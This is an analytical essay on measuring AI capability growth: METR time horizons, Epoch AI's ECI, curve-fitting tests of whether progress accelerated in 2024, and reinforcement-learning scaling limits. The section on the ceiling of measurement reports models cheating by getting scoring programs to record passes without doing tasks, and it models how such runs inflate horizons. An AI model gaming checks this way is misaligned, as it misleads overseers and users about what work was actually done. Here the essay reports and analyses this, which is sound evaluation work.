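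Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and METR estimates *h* and the slope β from the model's results. The formula is nearly the same as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The same curve gives the 80 percent time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found was four to six times shorter.

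According to the formula, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes would finish 93 percent of 3-minute tasks and 14 percent of 8-hour tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon can therefore fail at some tasks that take a person less than an hour and finish some that take much longer.

The result also depends on whose time METR measures. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to do some repair jobs on it. One job took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results matched the contractors' times better, so the time horizon is closer to the time a skilled newcomer would need than to the time an experienced employee would need.

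Dropping the failed attempts introduces another bias, because it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR paid its human testers to spend up to eight hours on a task, but when it calculated their time horizon the same way as for models, it got only about an hour and a half. METR considers that figure too low, since the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

These biases affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would also be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. A bias that grows with task length does change the doubling time. People failed most often on the long tasks, so METR may have underestimated the length of those tasks most, and therefore underestimated the pace of progress.

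The results also change when the tasks do. In January 2026 METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured. GPT-4's horizon fell from about 5 minutes, the figure in Second Thoughts' account of the first version, to 3.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from about 50 minutes to 60. The growth between these two models thus rose from tenfold to seventeenfold, and the implied doubling time fell from about seven months to under six. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old ranges of uncertainty, but those ranges are wide enough to considerably change the apparent speed in a comparison of only two models.

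### The missing unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither scale can measure how fast AI ability is growing. Calling progress "twice as fast" requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of improvement, as equal steps in degrees Celsius mean equal changes in temperature. Exam marks don't work this way. A pupil who gets six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not 50 percent better, and the gap between them may not equal the gap between pupils with six and eight. Benchmark results likewise show which model is better, but not by how much.

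In the ECI, the distances between models come from the assumed shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark score. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and that it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. A rise from 50 to 73 percent is the same improvement as a rise from 73 to 96 on the straight line, but on the logistic curve the second rise is more than twice as large.

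This matters little for the broad trend. Lewis found that the ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, which contain no distances. He is more worried about the tests. Researchers write benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many recent ones test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The scale may have shifted towards what the newest models do best, and Lewis suggests that this could account for some of the apparent speed-up in 2024.

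The objection also applies to METR's scale. Minutes are a real unit with a real zero, but here they measure how long a task takes a human, and nobody knows how ability relates to that time. METR's January 2026 values for four models show how much this matters.

| From one model to the next | Months between releases | Minutes gained per month | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.5 min) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 min) | 23.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
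| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 min) to GPT-5 (214 min) | 5.4 | 29 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 (214 min) to Claude Opus 4.5 (320 min) | 3.6 | 30 | 6.2 |

On a linear axis, where each minute takes up the same space, the line is almost flat until early 2025, then turns sharply upwards and keeps the same slope to the end. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space, the line rises from the start, becomes twice as steep in 2025 and then returns to roughly its old slope. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, progress therefore either continued at the same speed or slowed to half that speed, depending on the axis. The ECI shows almost no progress between them, since their scores are practically the same. Four uncertain estimates aren't enough to establish what happened in late 2025, and the choice of axis would remain open even with better ones.

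Lewis thinks a linear axis leads to absurd results. METR's later values are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. On a linear axis, he notes, that minor update would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a doctoral student answers in an hour, yet few would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If he is right, exponential growth in minutes corresponds to steady growth in ability.

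Ho and colleagues found that each additional unit of ability on their scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in minutes. Plotting the minutes on a logarithmic axis makes that curve straight too.

But equal steps on the logarithmic axis may not be equally hard for AI either. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly changes among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the table, about three of the four doublings between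 GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in the easy region. By that measure, the logarithmic axis overstates the progress made in those two years.

### Is a predictive scale enough?

A forecaster can reply that a scale need not measure true ability as long as it predicts something. One commenter on Lewis's essay compares this to engineering, where people list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, build a model connecting them, and keep checking whether it works. A forecast that the time horizon will reach 40 hours by a certain date is about human working time, so it can be checked whatever scale it is plotted on. So can the claim that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four. The lack of a unit for ability becomes a problem when someone then claims that AI ability itself is improving faster.

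Some evidence supports the reply. Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between ability and time horizon from about 60 percent of the models that METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62 percent for the typical single benchmark. The combined scale therefore captures information that individual tests miss. However, the combined scale and the time horizon both draw heavily on programming and reasoning, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

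Predicting future scores is harder than predicting one scale from another. A straight line fitted to frontier scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores, because reasoning models arrived at that point. Epoch AI ran a more systematic test by fitting eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data and checking them against models that came out later, mostly within six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could not establish the growth rate. A forecaster working in early 2024 also would not have known to fit a separate line for reasoning models.

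The scales are even less reliable for detecting a sudden acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, and their method usually detected it within two to three months. But in simulations with no change of speed, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm.

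METR has also tried a scale in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tried the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Dollars are a clearer unit than ECI points, and the score shows more than whether a model passed or failed. But the human cost figure is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and it covers only one task. A model's expenditure horizon could also rise because computing had become cheaper.

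### The ceiling on measurement

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this stage by early 2026. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

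With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected older models less. According to Lewis, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50 percent horizon by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and a steeper curve crosses 50 percent sooner.

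The May 2026 edition of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. This lower bound can't show whether the trend has sped up, because the true horizon could be 17 hours, which is close to Opus 4.6's, or 60 hours, which is five times Opus 4.6's.

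Adding longer tasks takes many hours of human work. The human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total. Timing three people on a single 100-hour task would take 300 hours, so about eight such tasks would take as long as all of those attempts. People also fail more often at long tasks, which leaves fewer successful attempts to average.

Cheating makes the top of the scale even less certain. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task as intended. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that models sometimes used forbidden methods on one research task, but this did not meaningfully affect their results. In June 2026, METR obtained three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider them robust.

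The way METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. In an invented example, a model honestly completes 40 percent of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, cheats on 30 percent and fails the other 30 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. If METR counts cheating as failure, the 50 percent horizon is about 10 hours. If it discards those attempts, the horizon is about 22 hours, and if it accepts them as successes, about 43. Counting cheats as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding them overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck. Accepting them gives the same credit for finding a loophole as for finishing the job.

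METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The new tasks extend the scale to longer tasks, but METR has partly estimated how long they would take people, and estimated times are a weaker basis for a doubling time than measured ones.

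Epoch AI can raise the ECI's ceiling more easily, because it can add a harder benchmark without timing how long people take on the tasks. But somebody still has to write harder benchmarks in time, and enough models have to score well above zero on them for the formula to place them on the scale.

### Why both scales favour tasks that a program can check

METR used only tasks that a program could score, because twelve models making eight attempts at each of 170 tasks produce more than 16,000 results, far more than experts could mark by hand. This excludes most work whose success is a matter of opinion or takes months to become clear. The ECI has the same bias because it relies on existing benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues say are probably weighted towards mathematics and reasoning.

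The bias can affect measured speed as well as measured level. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, because the results can be used to decide which attempts to reward. Models are therefore likely to improve fastest on the kind of task that the scales contain. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* similarly limits that estimate to "the kinds of tasks that we can easily measure".

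AI-written code can also pass an automatic check without being good work. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If that share stays constant, the scores overstate the models' level without distorting the trend. If the share is higher for newer models, the scores also exaggerate progress.

Critics disagree about how much these measurements still show. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin says we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are artificial and the human testers were a small, biased sample. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam agrees that automatic marking selects unusually clear-cut tasks, and argues that data from real work inside AI companies show much shorter horizons. METR's own checks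 partly answer Witkin. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones but improved at a similar rate on both. However, no task scored above 8 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, so the comparison covers only the tidier half of the scale.

For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to find out whether their judgement is also improving more slowly.

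## Did progress speed up in 2024?

AI progress was faster in 2024 than in 2023 on most measures that cover both years. Estimates range from 40 percent faster to about three times as fast, because analysts start the trend at different dates, count different models and use different scales. It is unclear whether the pace rose once or has kept rising. The most thorough test of this question is Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, published on 16 April 2026.

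### Testing curves on later models

A curve with more adjustable numbers can follow any set of points more closely, including their random errors. For example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with a formula in which base models and reasoning each have their own S-shaped growth. This formula follows the past horizons more closely than METR's exponential does, and it predicts a plateau in the near future, while the exponential keeps rising. The paper concedes that the comparison is not rigorous, because its formula has more adjustable numbers.

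METR rejects S-curves for a related reason. Growth in the time horizon had shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Epoch AI instead judged each curve by its predictions, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted a curve only to models released up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and measured the errors. It then added the next model and repeated the process until the data ran out. A curve that had just followed the noise in early scores would tend to miss the later ones. Before seeing the results, Epoch AI chose predictions up to six months ahead as its main test. That is far enough ahead to be a real forecast and still leaves data to check it against.

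In the eight formulas, *y* is the measure of ability and *t* is the time in years since the first model:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Changes once, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a single break | Changes at most once, at a date the method must find |
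| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For METR's scale, *y* is the logarithm of the time horizon, so acceleration means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

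### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks (including FrontierMath), and results from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to classify data.

On the first three, the reasoning split predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved about two to three times as fast. Epoch AI later fitted lines to ECI data of 1 September 2026. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the line for other models was at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models was at 137.3. The gap of 4.7 points equalled about nine months of progress at the older pace.

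The reasoning split had an advantage over the alternatives because Epoch AI knew in advance which change to build into it. For the piecewise line, Epoch AI had to locate the break from the scores alone. Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, let models do more computation while answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The timing of the break can't show how much each change contributed.

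Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which might explain the steady pace. If so, the speed-up on other benchmarks came from training on particular kinds of work and was not general. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration.

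### What this means for the singularity curve

Of the eight curves, only the hyperbola describes a mathematical singularity. The success of two straight lines is weak evidence against it: two lines describe a single change of speed with no further acceleration, but several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. Long before its infinite point, a hyperbola looks much like a quadratic or an exponential, and the three can't be reliably distinguished by six-month forecasts.

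In the Epoch AI data, for example, GPT-4 had an ECI score of 126.2 in March 2023, the early reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Two joined straight lines, with slopes of about 7 and 15 points a year, pass through all three points. So does a hyperbola that becomes infinite in April 2029. But that date depends heavily on o1-mini's score, which has a 90 percent interval of 133.0 to 138.0. If the score is at the bottom of that interval, the hyperbola becomes infinite in August 2027. If it is at the top, the date is July 2030.

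Using more models would narrow that range, but the instability is still a problem in practice. *Think Fast*, which measures time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, refitted a hyperbola to resampled data and found that the date of its singularity was highly sensitive to noise. An exponential was more stable and explained slightly more of the variation in horizons (87 percent, compared with 82 percent for the hyperbola).

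METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted its horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. Both comparisons favour a constant doubling time over a singularity, but they test the curves on the same data used to fit them. METR's data also end only six months after the first reasoning models appeared.

If a hyperbola fit future data best, that would not by itself show that AI was improving AI, since ever faster growth in spending could produce the same curve for a few years. The split between reasoning models and other models links the change of speed to a new way of training models, which human researchers could have introduced without much help from AI.

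### Why the ECI estimates differ

Epoch AI made an earlier estimate with ECI data up to December 2025. From 149 models, it picked the 17 that set a new record on release. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend and chose the one at which two joined lines best fit the scores. That date was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, an increase that Epoch AI reports as 90 percent.

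The same method applied to METR's first set of time horizons gave a bend in October 2024 and a speed-up of only 40 percent. The two scales measure different things, so their percentages need not agree.

The later Epoch AI estimate gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, so reasoning models improved about 2.2 times as fast. It uses data from March 2023 to June 2026 and leaves out models from before 2023. It sorts models by type instead of by date and counts records separately for each type, with 13 for reasoning models and 10 for the rest. The two groups overlap between September 2024 and February 2025.

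The bend in April 2024 doesn't have to correspond to any particular event that month. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model came out. Two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump, so fitting them to data that contains one puts the bend before the jump. If we use two separate lines instead and extend the later one backwards, it crosses the earlier one in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

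A dating problem may also have pushed the bend earlier. The older data list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, at 132.3 points in May 2024. The newer data split it into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7.

Progress may also have sped up among models without reasoning. In the Epoch AI data, their record score rose from GPT-4's 126.2 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. It then rose to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. The scores are uncertain, and splitting the period at the end of a slow stretch exaggerates the contrast. Still, the figures suggest that reasoning was not the only thing that changed in 2024. Companies may also have been improving the rest of their training.

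### Why METR's doubling times differ

METR's doubling time falls by more than half when the trend starts in 2024 instead of 2019. The figures below are from January 2026. The ranges are METR's confidence intervals, which it did not give for the bottom row. The last column is calculated from the newer doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time, first task set | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the newer pace |
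|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The rows cover overlapping periods. The figure since 2019 averages the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 with earlier growth. METR also did not retest models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the newer long-run figure uses their old horizons.

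Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from a slow stretch after GPT-4. On the first task set, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes fourteen months later, which is less than one doubling. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 171 days between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, but every 113 days when measured from GPT-4o, because starting in 2024 leaves out most of the slow stretch.

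The change of tasks also made the line between GPT-4 and GPT-5 steeper, because it lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend.

On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons doubled around every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's original tasks. The benchmark's task times are estimates of how long engineers who already know the code would take, and they may be especially low for the easier tasks. That would make weaker models' horizons too short and overstate the growth.

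Later models have not changed the long-run estimates much. Poleg, who charts METR's published results, reports doubling times of about 188 days since the start of the data and 129 days since 2023, using results up to April 2026.

### Faster than when?

The ECI also had a slow stretch after GPT-4. In the extended Epoch AI data, the best score rose from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, which is slightly faster than the pace after 2024. Over the next year, the best score rose by less than one point. Epoch AI's figure of 8.3 points a year for the period before April 2024 is therefore an average of a fast rise and a year with almost no change.

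The climb may have been slower than those numbers suggest, because few benchmarks link the oldest models to newer ones. Gopher's interval, for example, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially when it leaves out models from before 2023, but this can't show how fast the earlier climb was, because it removes the only fast stretch before the break. The April study also measured acceleration against a line that starts in 2023.

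The time horizon gives better support for a speed-up over the longer term. Kwa and colleagues (2025) put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds, which implies that the horizon doubled roughly every six months until GPT-4. It has clearly grown faster since 2024. They also found that o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025, lay above the trend since 2019, and a result that far above it would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006). But this was a single model, and they concluded only that the trend "may have accelerated". The models that METR tested over the rest of 2025 made that conclusion much firmer.

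### How to mistake steady progress for a break

More frequent releases can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose ability inside the companies rises steadily by 10 points a year, and they release a model once a year. The best public score is then an average of 5 points behind the companies' internal ability. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag shrinks to about 0.4 points. The best public score therefore rises by an extra 4.6 points around the time of the switch, even though ability has risen at the same speed throughout. Releases did become much more frequent after GPT-4's long lead ended, so this may account for some of the apparent speed-up in 2024.

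Releasing more models also makes it more likely that one will set a record by luck. If scores have a typical random error of 2 points, the top score among two equally able models will be about 1 point too high on average, and among ten about 3 points.

Epoch AI guarded against these effects by preparing each dataset in four ways:

- only models that set a record on release;
- the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
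- the best score available on each day;
- daily values on a straight line drawn from each record to the next.

The last version spreads each gain over the time since the previous record, which largely removes the effect of release frequency. The list of numbered models limits the effect of luck, because a model doesn't need a high score to be on it. Where the data consisted of separate releases, Epoch AI also measured prediction errors day by day, so that months with many releases would not count for more. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

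Having too few points is harder to fix. The April 2024 bend is based on 17 records, and two joined lines have four adjustable parameters, compared with two for a single line. Epoch AI therefore used two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, and the bend scored better on both. When it randomly resampled the 17 records, allowing repeats, the bend scored better about 90 percent of the time on one measure and 80 percent on the other. However, Epoch AI compared the bend only with a single straight line. A smoothly accelerating curve might have scored better than either, and Epoch AI did not test one until the April study.

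For that study, Epoch AI removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the period for the daily data, and checked whether a different curve then predicted best. It treated any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5 percent of these trials as close to the best. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. It can reveal when a result depends on one unusual model, but not when an error affects many models, as when benchmarks increasingly test the skills companies train for.

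The newest data points deserve the most suspicion because they most affect the slope of the recent trend. METR reported in March 2026 that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models. It had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The longest horizon estimates are also likely to be too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

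Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of just under 12 hours, which falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them are legitimate. Leaving them out lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 only slightly, from about 138 days to 153. It lengthens the doubling time over the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 much more, from 56 days to about 130, assuming that Opus 4.5's horizon stays the same.

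## Was the speed-up temporary, and did 2026 bring another?

The faster progress since 2024 will prove temporary if it came from a method that companies could scale up cheaply only because they had barely used it before. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, made this argument in October 2025 and expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. No slowdown had appeared on the ECI by November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above the trend line. That score could mean that progress had sped up again or that this one model was unusually strong.

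### Scaling up from a low base

A language model first learns to predict the next word, in a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, used very little reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so the company could use many times more of it without spending much more in total.

The table shows how long that can last. It sets the computing cost of pretraining at 1 and keeps it there.

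| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training cost | Effect of the next tenfold increase on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2 times as much |

Ord's example figures put o1 at about 1 percent and its successor, o3, at about 10 percent. A chart that Elon Musk's xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model had reached 100 percent, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. If every tenfold increase improves a model by roughly the same amount, going from 1 to 100 percent produces two such improvements and doubles the total cost. The next two improvements would multiply that doubled cost by 50.

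Ord also argued that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of computation. He compared two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Giving o1 about 100 times as much computation while it answered raised its score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent. Both charts show a roughly straight line when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would have to grow about 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20 to 80 percent.

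He then compared these methods with pretraining, which had grown about 100-fold between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. He roughly estimated that matching one of those steps takes about 1,000 times as much computation when a model answers, or a million times as much reinforcement learning. He thought companies had already increased reinforcement learning roughly a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by about a million, which is out of reach.

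Longer reasoning has a different limit, because a company pays for it every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training once. In one of Ord's comparisons, the reasoning model produced about 30 times as much text per answer as the model it came from, and most of the improvement depended on this extra length.

Progress can slow even if reinforcement learning keeps working. While it takes up 1 percent of the budget, a company can increase it a hundredfold and only about double the total. Once it takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard of AI trends, reports that computing for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase is about a third as large as a hundredfold one.

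The timing of the trend break supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the break roughly coincided with the growing focus on reinforcement learning. AI was not yet helping researchers much; the coding agents many programmers came to rely on arrived in 2025, at least half a year after the first reasoning models. The 2024 break is therefore poor evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and it gives no reason to expect the faster pace to sustain itself.

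*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a later slowdown, arguing that companies cannot keep increasing their spending at the current rate beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly than it does now, just as the supply of natural text runs out. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. The essay also cites signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, such training would add less once it had brought those abilities out.

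### The trend through 2026

If cheap increases in reinforcement learning had been driving progress, it should have started to slow as they ran out. It had not slowed by June 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, even though the second period began a month after xAI had apparently raised its reinforcement learning compute to the level of its pretraining compute.

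Even leaving out Fable 5.2, the best score in mid-November 2026 was 169.8. It would have been about 165 if progress had returned in June to the old pace of 6 points a year. The evidence for a slowdown was stronger in late August, when no released model had beaten Fable 5 for over eleven weeks and the frontier was about 2.5 points below the trend line. On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 and put the frontier 1.7 points above the line.

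These results count against a slowdown in 2026, but Ord expects the slowdown to begin in 2027. Companies may also have kept up the pace by spending more on each answer, which a straight trend line wouldn't show. Ord considers that kind of progress hard to sustain.

Extra spending on answers may not explain most of the improvement. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levels off at a time horizon of around ten minutes, however much text it produces, whereas GPT-5 goes past two hours. No practical amount of extra computation would let GPT-4o do GPT-5's longer tasks. Ord's exchange rates come largely from mathematics problems on which both the weaker and the stronger model can make some progress, so they may not apply to tasks the weaker model can't do at all.

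Prices in late 2026 also fit his account poorly. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than Fable 5.1, and produces text up to 30 percent faster. But a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task if it uses more of them. thezvi attributes Fable 5.2's rise from 42.5 to 51.4 percent on AutomationBench essentially to higher spending.

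Companies may also find another method before the current one stops producing gains. Pretraining drove most of the progress up to GPT-4, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning became important afterwards. A new method could start from a similarly low base, and companies could also return to larger pretraining runs. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can say when the next method will arrive or how much it will add. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the following 12 months, although it changed its mind about those bottlenecks several times during the work.

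### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and two months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much better hacking skills. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined whether these advances were the start of a new trend. Epoch AI had not scored Mythos, but an outside estimate of its ECI score was about 161, close to the trend line's value of about 159.5. Gary Marcus also thought Mythos was close to the existing trend.

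On Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, however, Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in only two. The AECI includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to notes entitled *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the internal and public data for its scores to be directly comparable with Epoch's. Todd guessed that the AECI contained more programming and agentic tasks, which would make it more relevant to a feedback loop in AI research.

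A commenter on his essay pointed out that the two readings came from the same data. The outside estimate was Anthropic's score converted to Epoch's scale, so that people could compare Mythos with OpenAI and Google models as well as earlier Claude models.

Epoch's later scores largely resolve the conflict. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, about two points below the trend line. Mythos scored 161 two months later, a gain of 6 points, or about five months of progress at the usual pace. But the best public model in early April was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. Mythos beat that by only 2.4 points, about two months of progress in one month. Most of the apparent acceleration was therefore Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

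The estimate of 161 may also have been slightly too high. Todd had heard that Anthropic set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, whereas Epoch AI sets the original June version at 130 and gives the October version 134.3. If GPT-5 is at 150 on both scales, the gap between it and the October version would be 20 points on Anthropic's scale but 15.7 on Epoch AI's, so Anthropic's scale would inflate every lead over GPT-5 by about 27 percent. The outside estimate had corrected for only part of this.

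Todd considered four explanations for Mythos's strong results on agentic coding:

- The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after a period behind its rivals.
- Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Such an increase brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months.
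- Models could be acquiring general planning and error-correction skills, which would make ever longer tasks easier to learn.
- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

He favoured the fluke and the large training run as explanations. He doubted that AI assistance could have tripled the pace, because the researchers building Mythos had only earlier, weaker models to help them, and research also depends on computing supply. A commenter questioned the idea of general planning skills by comparing AI with junior programmers, who can't automatically direct a project of several years just because they can finish a task of several weeks.

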